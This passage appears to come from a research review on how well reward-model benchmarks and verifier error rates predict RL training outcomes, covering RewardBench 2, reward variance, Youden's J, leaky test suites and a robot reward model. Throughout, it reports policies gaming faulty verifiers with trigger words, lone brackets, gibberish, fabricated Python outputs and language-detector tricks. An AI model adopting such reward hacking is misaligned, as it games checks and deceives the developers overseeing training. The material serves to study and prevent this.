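Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the score of the policy trained on it is 0.72. Without the three poor reward models, it is −0.72. A benchmark can therefore look useful mainly because the sample includes some very bad reward models, which a developer would have rejected anyway. The three reward models built on Llama had the highest benchmark scores and gave the best results in best-of-N sampling, but training policies against them with PPO brought little improvement.

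These PPO results also provide little evidence about overoptimisation, because the researchers reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs. If true reward rose and then collapsed, the table would show only the peak.

### Choosing among strong reward models

Developers rarely choose between a good reward model and a terrible one. In the *RewardBench 2* results, the nine good reward models from the Tulu line differ by 19 points on the benchmark, but their policies differ by only 1.2 points. The correlation within this group is −0.26, which is too weak in a sample of nine to mean much. Picking the highest scorer among them would make almost no difference to the policy's performance.

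Frick and colleagues compared strong reward models using human participants. They used each of nine popular, high-scoring reward models from RewardBench to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The base policy wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the answer that the reward model scored highest became the preferred answer, and one from a randomly chosen rank became the rejected answer.

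They then put the trained policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The table shows the resulting ratings alongside one of the benchmark measures, each reward model's accuracy in telling correct answers from incorrect ones across five tests.

| Reward model | Accuracy on correctness | Arena score of the trained policy |
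|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 0.62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.60 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.61 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 0.63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.61 | 1172 |

The untrained policy scored 1178, and each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Four of these nine highly rated reward models therefore produced no measurable improvement. The best and worst policies differ by 44 points, which on the site's usual scale means people would prefer the better one about 56% of the time.

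The correlation between the two columns is 0.60, but it falls close to zero without the most and least accurate reward models. A developer choosing between the two InternLM2 reward models by accuracy would pick the larger one, although the smaller one produced a policy that was 31 points better.

Accuracy on human preferences predicted the ratings better. Frick and colleagues measured it on 16,038 earlier votes from Chatbot Arena and reported a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and downstream performance. With only nine reward models, the standard 95% confidence interval is about 0.22 to 0.95. The real value is probably towards the lower end, because Frick and colleagues compared many measures on the same nine policies and highlighted the best.

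The benchmark and the outcome also came from the same website. If its users like a certain style, a reward model that favours that style will do well on both. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the ratings for style, their correlations with accuracy on human preferences fell slightly, while their correlations with accuracy on correctness did not change.

In the same experiment, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. One likely reason is that the researchers had chosen reward models near the top of RewardBench, where differences in score may reflect noise or tuning to the benchmark more than quality. *RewardBench 2* found a possible sign of such tuning. Scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed less for other developers' reward models than for those its own team had trained.

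Wen and colleagues measured how well a developer would do by always choosing the most accurate reward model. For each true reward, they took the most accurate of the nine proxies and ranked its policy among the nine, then averaged 1/rank across the true rewards. This average would be 1 if the most accurate proxy always produced the best policy, 0.5 if it always produced the second best, and about 0.31 if the proxy were chosen at random. It was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO. Choosing by accuracy was clearly better than guessing, but under PPO it did not reliably identify the best reward model even when the models differed only in label noise.

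### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

The same reward model can also work well for training one policy and badly for another. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer an explanation based on reward variance, which is the variance of the scores a reward model gives to a policy's answers to a prompt. This variance is large only when the reward model gives clearly different scores to answers the policy is likely to write.

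Policy-gradient training, which includes PPO, changes the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. The simplest case is a policy that stores one number, called a logit, for each answer and turns these numbers into probabilities. Raising the logit of answer y changes the average reward at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward),

where π(y) is the probability of the answer and r(y) its score. The length of the gradient is the square root of the sum of the squares of these rates. Since a squared probability is never larger than the probability itself, that sum is at most the reward variance. If the policy's likely answers all have almost the same score, the gradient is therefore close to zero. The KL penalty does not help, because at the starting policy it is at its minimum and has no slope.

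A small gradient might still grow quickly once training begins. Razin and colleagues rule this out for language models in general by proving that higher derivatives also shrink with the reward variance. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3),

averaged over the training prompts. For example, if the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time grows tenfold. The result applies to the true reward as well as the proxy, because both can change only as fast as the policy does.

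This bound does not include accuracy, which depends on the order of the scores, while variance depends on the distances between them. Suppose a policy has three possible answers to a prompt and almost always writes one of the first two.

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 50% | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Incomplete | 50% | 0.5 | 0.98 | −1.0 |
| Gibberish | Almost 0% | 0 | −1.00 | 0.9 |

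Scorer A correctly ranks every pair among a complete answer, an incomplete answer and gibberish. Scorer B scores gibberish above the incomplete answer, so its accuracy is only 67%. But the policy is likely to produce only the complete and incomplete answers, and B separates those two by 2 points, while A separates them by only 0.02. With the same step size, the policy takes 100 times as long to learn the complete answer from A as from B.

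Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly. They also show that a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can train the policy quickly, because it gives one good answer a much higher score than all others.

Suppose a weaker policy writes incomplete answers and gibberish equally often, and almost never a complete answer. Scorer A rates incomplete answers 1.98 points above gibberish, so training on it quickly teaches the policy to avoid gibberish, while training on Scorer B teaches it to write gibberish. The better scorer therefore depends on the policy, and no ranking based on the scorers alone can be right for both policies.

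Putting the scorers on a common scale, as Razin and colleagues do with their reward models before comparing them, would not help here, because both already use almost the whole range from −1 to 1 and A uses most of that range for gibberish. GRPO divides by the spread of scores for each prompt, so it would learn equally fast from A and B in this example. The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on the training algorithm, although Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also held in experiments with GRPO.

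Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. This may partly explain why accuracy predicts best-of-N results more reliably than PPO results.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using the public reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They also made an artificial scorer that ranked answers exactly as the true reward did but gave them scores that were closer together. The table covers three of the proxies, the artificial scorer and the true reward.

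| Scorer | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Artificial scorer | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate artificial scorer raised true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the proxies raised true reward more than training on the true reward did. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers, and 0.94 with an average of the two.

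These correlations come from only a few scorers, one of which was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. They show that accuracy can fail as a predictor, but not how often it does among ordinary reward models. They also describe only the early part of training. When Razin and colleagues trained for longer against proxies, true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. A developer with a small training budget may therefore prefer a reward model with high variance, while one who plans to optimise hard has more reason to prefer an accurate one.

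A second experiment used four public reward models to train several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The best reward model differed between policies. One reward model, with a RewardBench score of only 65.4, had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in proxy reward. It did not produce the largest gains in true reward because it was too inaccurate.

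Low variance could explain why the Llama-based reward models in *RewardBench 2* did so badly with a Tulu policy, but the paper did not measure it. It did find that reward models tend to favour answers from the language model they were built on, which is another possible cause. It recommends applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model, instead of using that reward model itself.

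### Test sets that predict better

The answers in a benchmark matter as much as the reward models tested on it. Kim and colleagues compared 16 designs for a maths benchmark by how well each predicted overoptimisation. For each of 14 reward models, they fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-N curve to the proxy score and to true reward, up to N = 1,024. They measured overoptimisation as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true-reward curve. This measure is zero when the proxy score and true reward rise together.

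This measure predicted the accuracy of PPO-trained policies well, with an r² (the squared correlation) above 0.7. It also predicted best-of-N results well, which is less surprising because the measure itself comes from a best-of-N experiment. Measuring it takes more than 500,000 model calls per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a benchmark that would give similar information with fewer calls. The table shows how well some of their designs matched the measure, using two different policies.

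| Correct solution | Incorrect solutions | r², MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | r², Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 1 from an early GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 from an early GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | 3 versions of one GPT-4o solution in different styles | 0.21 | 0.07 |
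| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | 3 from randomly chosen models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | 9 from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The maths part of RewardBench uses the design in the top row, which predicted almost nothing about how the trained policies performed. Its correct solutions were written by people, who skip steps, and averaged 219 tokens, while the incorrect, machine-written solutions averaged 407. A reward model can score highly on such pairs by recognising length or style without checking the mathematics. During optimisation, though, it has to compare answers from a single policy, which all have a similar style.

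Adding incorrect solutions helped if they came from different models. Here the reward model gets credit only if it scores the correct solution above every incorrect one. This is closer to best-of-N selection, where a single overrated answer can be chosen over the correct one. For example, a reward model that wins each comparison 90% of the time, independently of the others, would beat all nine incorrect solutions only 39% of the time. Giving credit for the average result over the nine pairs instead lowered the r² from 0.94 to 0.85 for the first policy. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, an earlier paper by the same group, also found that comparing one correct solution with many incorrect ones predicted optimised policies much better than RewardBench did.

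Wen and colleagues found a smaller benefit from using more answers per prompt. Going from two to five raised the correlation between accuracy and outcome from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. With a fixed budget for human comparisons, the advantage largely disappeared under PPO. Their reward models differed only in label noise, which probably affects all kinds of answer similarly, so testing on more varied answers added less information.

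The same difference may explain why two studies disagree about whether to test reward models on the policy's own answers. Wen and colleagues did not get consistently better predictions by using answers from the policy they were going to optimise. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on the dataset's answers but low accuracy on the policy's own were poor at training the policy. But they had trained their reward models on different kinds of answer, so a model could have high accuracy on one kind and low accuracy on the other. Public reward models also differ in their training data, so a developer choosing among them has more reason to test them on the policy's own answers.

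The quality of the answers also matters. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the most informative pairs combined a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-N, and a very good answer with a middling one for PPO. The difference is probably because PPO pushes the policy further toward high-quality answers, which the reward model must still rank correctly.

Testing reward models on the same kind of prompt as the task improved predictions only for best-of-N. With that method, accuracy on maths prompts was the best predictor of maths results, with a correlation of 0.61. Under PPO that correlation was 0.15, and accuracy on safety prompts predicted maths results better, at 0.31. Wen and colleagues suggest that under PPO, training on one kind of prompt affects results on others, as one would expect when the policy uses the same parameters for all prompts.

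This interaction gives developers a reason to check a reward model's weakest category as well as its average. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the human ratings better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training. High overall accuracy can hide such a weakness. The section on forecasts describes the same problem with robot rewards.

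Kim and colleagues warn against choosing a benchmark only because it matches their measure of overoptimisation. One design that matched the measure with an r² of almost 0.9 predicted PPO results with an r² of 0.74, while another design predicted PPO results with an r² above 0.83. They compare this to Goodhart's law and recommend using the degree of overoptimisation as a tool rather than as the goal. With 14 reward models, a difference this large could easily be due to chance. But the measure comes from best-of-N, so a benchmark tuned to match it perfectly would also miss whatever best-of-N misses about PPO.

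## Training against verifiers with known errors

Researchers have tested whether a verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates predict the outcome of RLVR, both by adding errors to a perfect verifier and by training against verifiers that were already faulty. Random errors mostly slow training, but errors that follow a pattern can halt progress early or ruin the policy, even if the verifier makes very few of them at the start.

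### Random errors and Youden's J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the two error rates into a single number called Youden's J:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate.

The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often has a J of 0. J is negative when the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones.

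Let p be the share of a policy's answers to a prompt that are wrong. A correct answer earns J more reward than a wrong one on average. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, so the difference in the training signal is J/σ. Rad and colleagues show that p then changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so J alone determines the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out, provided the policy sometimes answers correctly to begin with. If J is below zero, they take over. Noise therefore changes the speed of learning but not its end point, as long as J stays positive.

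Verifier errors can slow training a great deal. If a verifier makes both kinds of error 25% of the time, J is 0.5 and, by the formula above, training runs at half the speed it would with a perfect verifier when half the answers are wrong, a third of the speed when 10% are wrong, and a ninth when 1% are. Late in training, the share of wrong answers, p, shrinks in proportion to 1/time if the verifier has any false negatives, and to 1/time² if it has none. Cutting p tenfold therefore takes about 10 times as much total training time with false negatives, but only about 3 times as much without them. With a KL penalty, the end point also depends on J, because training settles where the pull of the reward balances the penalty's pull towards the base policy.

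To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with GRPO and no KL penalty. They checked each program with a test suite, then randomly flipped the verdict at fixed rates. The untrained model solved 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt. The table shows averages over five runs of 1,410 steps.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
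|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The claim about the end point remains untested, because training stopped while the runs with noisy verifiers were still well behind. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about where the curves would finish.

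The two verifiers with a J of 0.3 gave different results, which Rad and colleagues take as a sign that false positives do more harm. Their equation suggests that this holds only on hard problems. On a prompt that the policy answers correctly 12.8% of the time, it predicts that learning is about 2.3 times as fast with only false negatives as with only false positives. The two speeds are equal when half the answers are correct, and above that rate learning is faster with only false positives.

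### Errors that follow a pattern

In these experiments, every wrong answer had the same chance of passing, so the policy had nothing to exploit. Real verifiers' errors usually depend on what the answer says. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls such errors systematic and compares them with random ones.

The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these sums perfectly, so the researchers always knew the true reward and could introduce any errors they chose. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using 256 answers per step (four to each of 64 problems). They then tested each model on 500 new problems.

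| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy | OLMo3-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a displayed LaTeX equation | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
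| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the results into three outcomes. In a *delay*, accuracy lags behind that of a model trained with a perfect verifier but ends up at a similar level. In a *plateau*, accuracy rises but levels off below that level. In a *collapse*, it falls, sometimes to almost zero. Random errors and systematic false negatives caused delays, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. Systematic false positives caused plateaus and collapses. The pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

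J would have ranked these verifiers badly. The verifier that accepted a random half of wrong answers had a J of 0.5 throughout and did little damage. The "python" verifier destroyed both models, although its J was close to 1 at first because its false-positive rate was very low.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a policy works through the sum in words in 99% of its answers, which are right 20% of the time, and uses Python code in the other 1%, which are always wrong. If the verifier's only mistake is to accept anything containing "python", its false-positive rate is 1.2% and its J is 0.99. But Python answers always receive the reward, while answers in words receive it only 20% of the time. If training could change only how often the policy uses each style, a tilt strength of 10 would raise the share of Python answers from 1% to 97%, cut accuracy from 20% to below 1%,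 and raise the false-positive rate to almost 100%. Real training can also improve the arithmetic, so the outcome depends partly on which change the policy learns faster.

### Why one word stalled training and another destroyed it

Both trigger words guaranteed the reward, but the policies also changed their answers in other ways. Under the "Certainly" verifier, the policy opened with "Certainly!" and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. Under the "python" verifier, it wrote Python code followed by a made-up output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

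Once every answer contains "Certainly", every answer earns the same reward, so GRPO has no differences to learn from and accuracy stays roughly where it was. The verifier that accepted approximate answers stalled training in the same way, and its false-positive rate was nearly 100% by about step 50. With "python", the policy had to stop working through the sum before all its answers could earn the same reward.

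Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger. They score each answer with the true verifier, subtract the average score for that problem and divide by the standard deviation. The conditional advantage is the average of these values over the answers that contain the trigger. Suppose two of four answers to a problem are correct. Correct answers then have a value of +1 and wrong ones −1. A trigger that appears in both correct answers and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of +0.33. If it appears in one correct answer and both wrong ones, its conditional advantage is −0.33.

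They then trained a separate OLMo model for each of about 60 three-word triggers that appeared in 5–15% of the base model's answers. Four of them show the pattern:

| Trigger | Conditional advantage | Share of base model's answers | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
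| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

A trigger that correlates with correct work spreads and causes a plateau, whether it starts out common or fairly rare. One that correlates with wrong answers tends to cause a collapse if it is common and to fade away if it is rarer. The model trained on "reason step by" learned to repeat its instructions over and over without answering.

An auditor could measure both quantities before training, so they are more useful than J for this purpose. But the auditor would need to know the trigger already and have a true verifier to score the answers. Egashira and colleagues found the pattern in completed runs and did not use it to forecast new ones.

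### A smaller error region with a worse result

The verifier that accepted approximate answers treated overestimates and underestimates alike. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range, keeping only the part above or only the part below the correct value. The narrower verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training went worse, especially for OLMo.

They suggest that a one-sided range pushes the policy towards overestimating or underestimating. If the correct value is 100 and the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, a policy that makes small random mistakes does best by aiming for 100. Accepting only 100 to 110 removes half of the false positives, but a policy aiming for 100 then loses the reward for every slight underestimate, so it does better by aiming for 105.

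False negatives can be very common and still do little lasting harm if the policy can avoid them. In one experiment, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated words that fooled the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. If the verifier had instead rejected every answer to a certain type of problem, the policy could not have avoided the error and would have learned nothing from those problems.

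### A test suite with natural leaks

Experiments with planted triggers show what can happen, but developers also need to know how much damage ordinary faults do. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tests this with MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks with about three tests each. MBPP+ extends it with about 105 more tests per task. Zhang trained models on the same 250 tasks with either the original tests or the extra tests as the verifier, changing nothing else. A false positive here is a program that passes the original tests but fails the extra ones.

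The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, with five runs of 400 GRPO steps per verifier. Zhang repeated the experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Zhang preregistered the main hypotheses, including the largest acceptable loss of 1.5 percentage points on 292 held-out tasks.

Models trained on the extra tests did better on those tasks by only 0.20 points, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75. That is well inside the 1.5-point margin, but the margin was generous. Both kinds of training raised the held-out pass rate by only about 2 points, so a loss of 1.5 points would have erased most of the gain, and a loss of 0.75 would still have erased roughly a third.

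The share of false positives among rewarded programs stayed flat in the Qwen and Llama models and fell slightly in the DeepSeek model. It also did not grow in preregistered follow-up runs of 800 steps with the DeepSeek and Llama models. The DeepSeek result is fairly strong evidence against growth, but the Llama runs had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of four points.

The average hides many rewards for wrong programs, however. Zhang classified all 2,821 rewarded false positives from the main model's runs under written rules and found that about 48% were wrong programs (95% interval 36% to 61%). The rest failed the extra tests for other reasons, such as a faulty test, an invalid input or a timeout. An auditor who counted every failure on the stricter test suite as a wrong program would therefore have overstated the number of wrong programs rewarded by about a factor of two. Zhang's estimate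 started at 69% and fell as Zhang found more failures with these other causes. The share of wrong programs was 45% for the DeepSeek model and 63% for the Llama model, though Zhang checked the Llama programs less thoroughly.

A static audit predicted which tasks would produce more false positives during training. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the base model and measured the share of those passing the original tests that failed the extra ones. The rank correlation between this share and the false-positive share during training was 0.80 for Qwen, 0.81 for DeepSeek and 0.70 for Llama. In the Qwen runs, false positives made up 46% of rewarded programs on the 77 tasks that the audit flagged and 2% on the other 173.

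This is among the best results for a static audit, but the prediction was easy because the policy changed so little. The base models already wrote most of the same kinds of wrong program, and training kept rewarding those programs, so the audit only had to predict that the same errors would continue on each task. It did not predict damage to the final policy. On held-out tasks that the audit flagged, the Qwen model did 1.6 points worse when trained on the original tests, while the DeepSeek model did 1.4 points better.

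### Accurate verifiers that fail in training

Some verifiers are language models, and their weaknesses are harder to list than missing tests. *From Accuracy to Robustness* compared several in a two-stage system for maths. A program first matched each answer against the answer key, and a language model then rechecked the answers the program rejected. The program was almost never wrong when it accepted an answer, but it rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, and more when a stronger model wrote them.

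Adding an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model as the second stage raised the trained policy's average test score from 55.0 to 57.3. When the researchers fine-tuned that model to verify answers more accurately, the policy's best score was only 55.6. After about 450 iterations, the proxy reward rose sharply while the true reward, as judged by GPT-4o, fell steeply. The policy had learned to output a single character such as "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, which the verifier accepted.

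The researchers also attacked the verifiers directly by submitting fake answers to 471 problems. The J values below are rough estimates from the published precision and recall on the training dataset's second-stage answers, assuming that about 7% of those answers were correct.

| Second-stage verifier | Estimated J | Accepts empty symbols | Accepts gibberish | Did the policy exploit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
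| Ordinary 1.5B model | 0.48 | 23.6% | 20.8% | No |
| The same model, fine-tuned to verify | 0.56 | 29.5% | 10.6% | Yes |
| xVerify-3B | 0.64 | 0.2% | 0.0% | No |

Fine-tuning improved the verifier's J but made it worse to train against, yet the verifier with the highest J was also the safest to train against. Accuracy and robustness are therefore separate properties, but a verifier can have both. xVerify gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, which the researchers think gives a misleading answer less opportunity to influence it.

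The fine-tuned verifier wrongly accepted only about 2% of the wrong answers in the audit. Those answers came from a capable 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which was unlikely to submit a lone bracket. The direct attacks exposed the weakness, but they did not predict which verifier the policy would exploit. The ordinary model accepted gibberish twice as often as the fine-tuned one, yet the policy did not exploit it during training. The researchers suspect that their policy was too weak to find the ordinary model's fault. Chance is a less likely explanation, because policies also exploited the fine-tuned verifier in training on a second maths dataset and on general science questions.

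Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, found that accuracy did go with better training. Their benchmark has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer. Because the two kinds of answer are equally common, accuracy on it equals (1 + J)/2, so their results also test J. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems with each of five verifiers:

| Verifier | Accuracy | Implied J |
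|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 |
| math-verify (a rule-based program) | 67.0% | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61.0% | 0.22 |

The two most accurate verifiers produced large improvements. Yan and colleagues report that weaker ones could make the policy worse, which random errors should not do when J is positive. Either the errors followed a pattern, or J was lower on the policy's own answers than on the benchmark.

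With only five verifiers, the comparison mainly separates good ones from poor ones, as the *RewardBench 2* correlation did for reward models. The fine-tuned verifier in *From Accuracy to Robustness* was only slightly more accurate than the ordinary one, and a single exploitable fault can easily matter more than such a small difference.

### Which errors a policy can learn to exploit

The studies disagree much less once the errors are sorted by whether one trick works on many problems. No trick can exploit random flips. Leaks in a test suite allow many small tricks, each tied to a particular task's tests. For example, a program that mishandles empty lists might pass because none of its three tests uses one, but the same mistake will fail on a task that does test for it. GRPO also gives equal reward to a false positive and a correct program in the same group, so it doesn't favour the false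 positive. This probably explains why the leaks in Zhang's study persisted without growing. By contrast, the word "python" or a lone bracket works on every problem, so each success makes the trick more likely on all of them.

For a model to adopt a general exploit, the exploit must also earn more reward than honest attempts. When Egashira and colleagues accepted "python" answers only 80% of the time, neither model fully collapsed, and at 50% the models stopped exploiting the fault. Honest attempts earn less reward on harder problems, so the same fault is probably more dangerous on a more difficult training set.

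A policy can also exploit a fault only if it happens to produce the output that triggers it. In Egashira and colleagues' runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote the word "python", so it trained normally against the "python" verifier, under which the other models collapsed. Other faults harmed it more. It levelled off lower than the base models with the "Certainly" verifier, and it collapsed under most of the verifiers that accepted approximate answers. An audit of the verifier alone could not have predicted these differences. Some faults are also hard to exploit. When the verifier accepted any answer within a certain length range, the false-positive rate usually stayed below 30%, and the policies exploited the fault most when the range was near their normal length.

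Longer training gives the policy more chances to find a fault. Each of Egashira and colleagues' main runs produced 128,000 answers, so a trick too rare to appear in an audit of a few thousand could still occur several times. The maths policy in *From Accuracy to Robustness* appeared to train normally for 450 iterations, so stopping at 400 would have made its verifier look safe. Zhang's runs do not rule out a similar delay in larger models or longer runs. The section on forecasts covers predicting when exploitation will begin, and the section on adversarial audits covers searching for loopholes in advance.

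Developers can also recheck the verifier during training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* used GPT-4o to judge the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint, which revealed the gap between proxy and true reward. Egashira and colleagues trained against the true verifier on some steps. Using it on one step in ten prevented most of the harm from "Certainly" and from approximate answers. With "python", training still collapsed at that rate, and the true verifier was needed on every second step. Even then, the policies usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work, so the faulty verifier still accepted almost everything.

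## Forecasts made before training and checked afterwards

Egashira and colleagues identified the dangerous trigger words only after training policies on them. A stricter test is to write down a forecast, train the policy, and then compare the forecast with the result. Three studies from 2026 do this or come close to it. One predicts whether a robot will learn to act on the wrong object, another when a coding model will start to cheat on most problems, and the third whether a limited number of extra checks will stop such cheating. All three base their forecasts on both the scorer and samples from the policy the researchers plan to train.

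### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

Visual reward models score a robot's attempt at a task from camera images and a written instruction. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An existing reward model, Robometer, used eight frames of each attempt to estimate the probability that the robot had succeeded. The researchers checked each attempt against the simulator's records and counted it as a wrong-object failure if the robot did not open the middle drawer far enough and pulled the upper one more than 20 mm further out.

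Before training, they ran the starting policy 512 times. An AUC of 0.5 would mean that the scores do no better than chance.

| Outcome | Attempts | Mean Robometer score | AUC of successes against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 88 | 0.64 | |
| Wrong-object failure | 72 | 0.61 | 0.539 |
| Other failure | 352 | about 0.18 | 0.914 |
| All failures | 424 | about 0.25 | 0.850 |

Robometer barely distinguishes opening the right drawer from opening the wrong one, but an auditor who looked only at the overall AUC of 0.850 would conclude that it separates success from failure well. The overall figure is an average of the two AUCs above it, weighted by the number of failures of each kind, and 83% of failures were of the easy kind. Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUC would have been 0.76.

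The researchers then trained the policy with PPO, either on Robometer's score or on the simulator's record of how far the middle drawer had opened, with five runs each. Training on Robometer raised the success rate from 17.2% to 27.4% and wrong-object failures from 14.1% to 25.0%. Training on the simulator's record raised the success rate by 13.9 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 1.6 points, the latter within the margin of error. A developer who checked only Robometer's AUC before training and the success rate afterwards would have seen no sign of the rise in wrong-object failures.

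Successes and wrong-object failures both became more common because their mean rewards were well above average. By the covariance rule, weak optimisation makes such outcomes more common. The average was 0.32 because most of the starting policy's attempts achieved little and scored low. In runs from a second starting policy, Luo and colleagues compared attempts with the same random seed before and after training, and found that 302 failures of other kinds had become successes and 189 had become wrong-object failures.

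Robometer could recognise the task of opening a drawer, but not which drawer the instruction named. When the researchers rescored the recordings with the instruction "pick up the cup", every score fell close to zero. When they changed the instruction to name the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those that opened the top one.

### The check and its nine forecasts

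Luo and colleagues used this explanation to design a check that developers can run before training. A developer runs the starting policy, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores all of them with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with, the check predicts that training will make them more common. In their studies, the check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

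The attempts that a wrong attempt competes with differ between the two tasks. On the drawer task, pulling the wrong drawer can replace any other attempt, so the check compares its score with the average score of all attempts. In the second task, a robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that was either blue or nearly the same red. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position. In one scene with the near-red decoy, 74% of its stacks used the cube in the first position, and 78% did after the researchers swapped the two cubes. Stacking the decoy therefore takes the place of stacking the target, so the check compares the scores for stacking each cube.

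The table lists all nine tests. Robometer's "own recipe" penalises the robot for each step, adds the reward model's estimate of progress, and ends the attempt once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. The text below describes the repaired reward.

| Test | Mean score: wrong object | Mean score: success | Mean score: all | Forecast | Wrong-object rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
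| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.32 | Rise (made afterwards) | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B, another reward model | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.79 | Rise | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's own recipe | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.63 | Rise | 14% → 25% |
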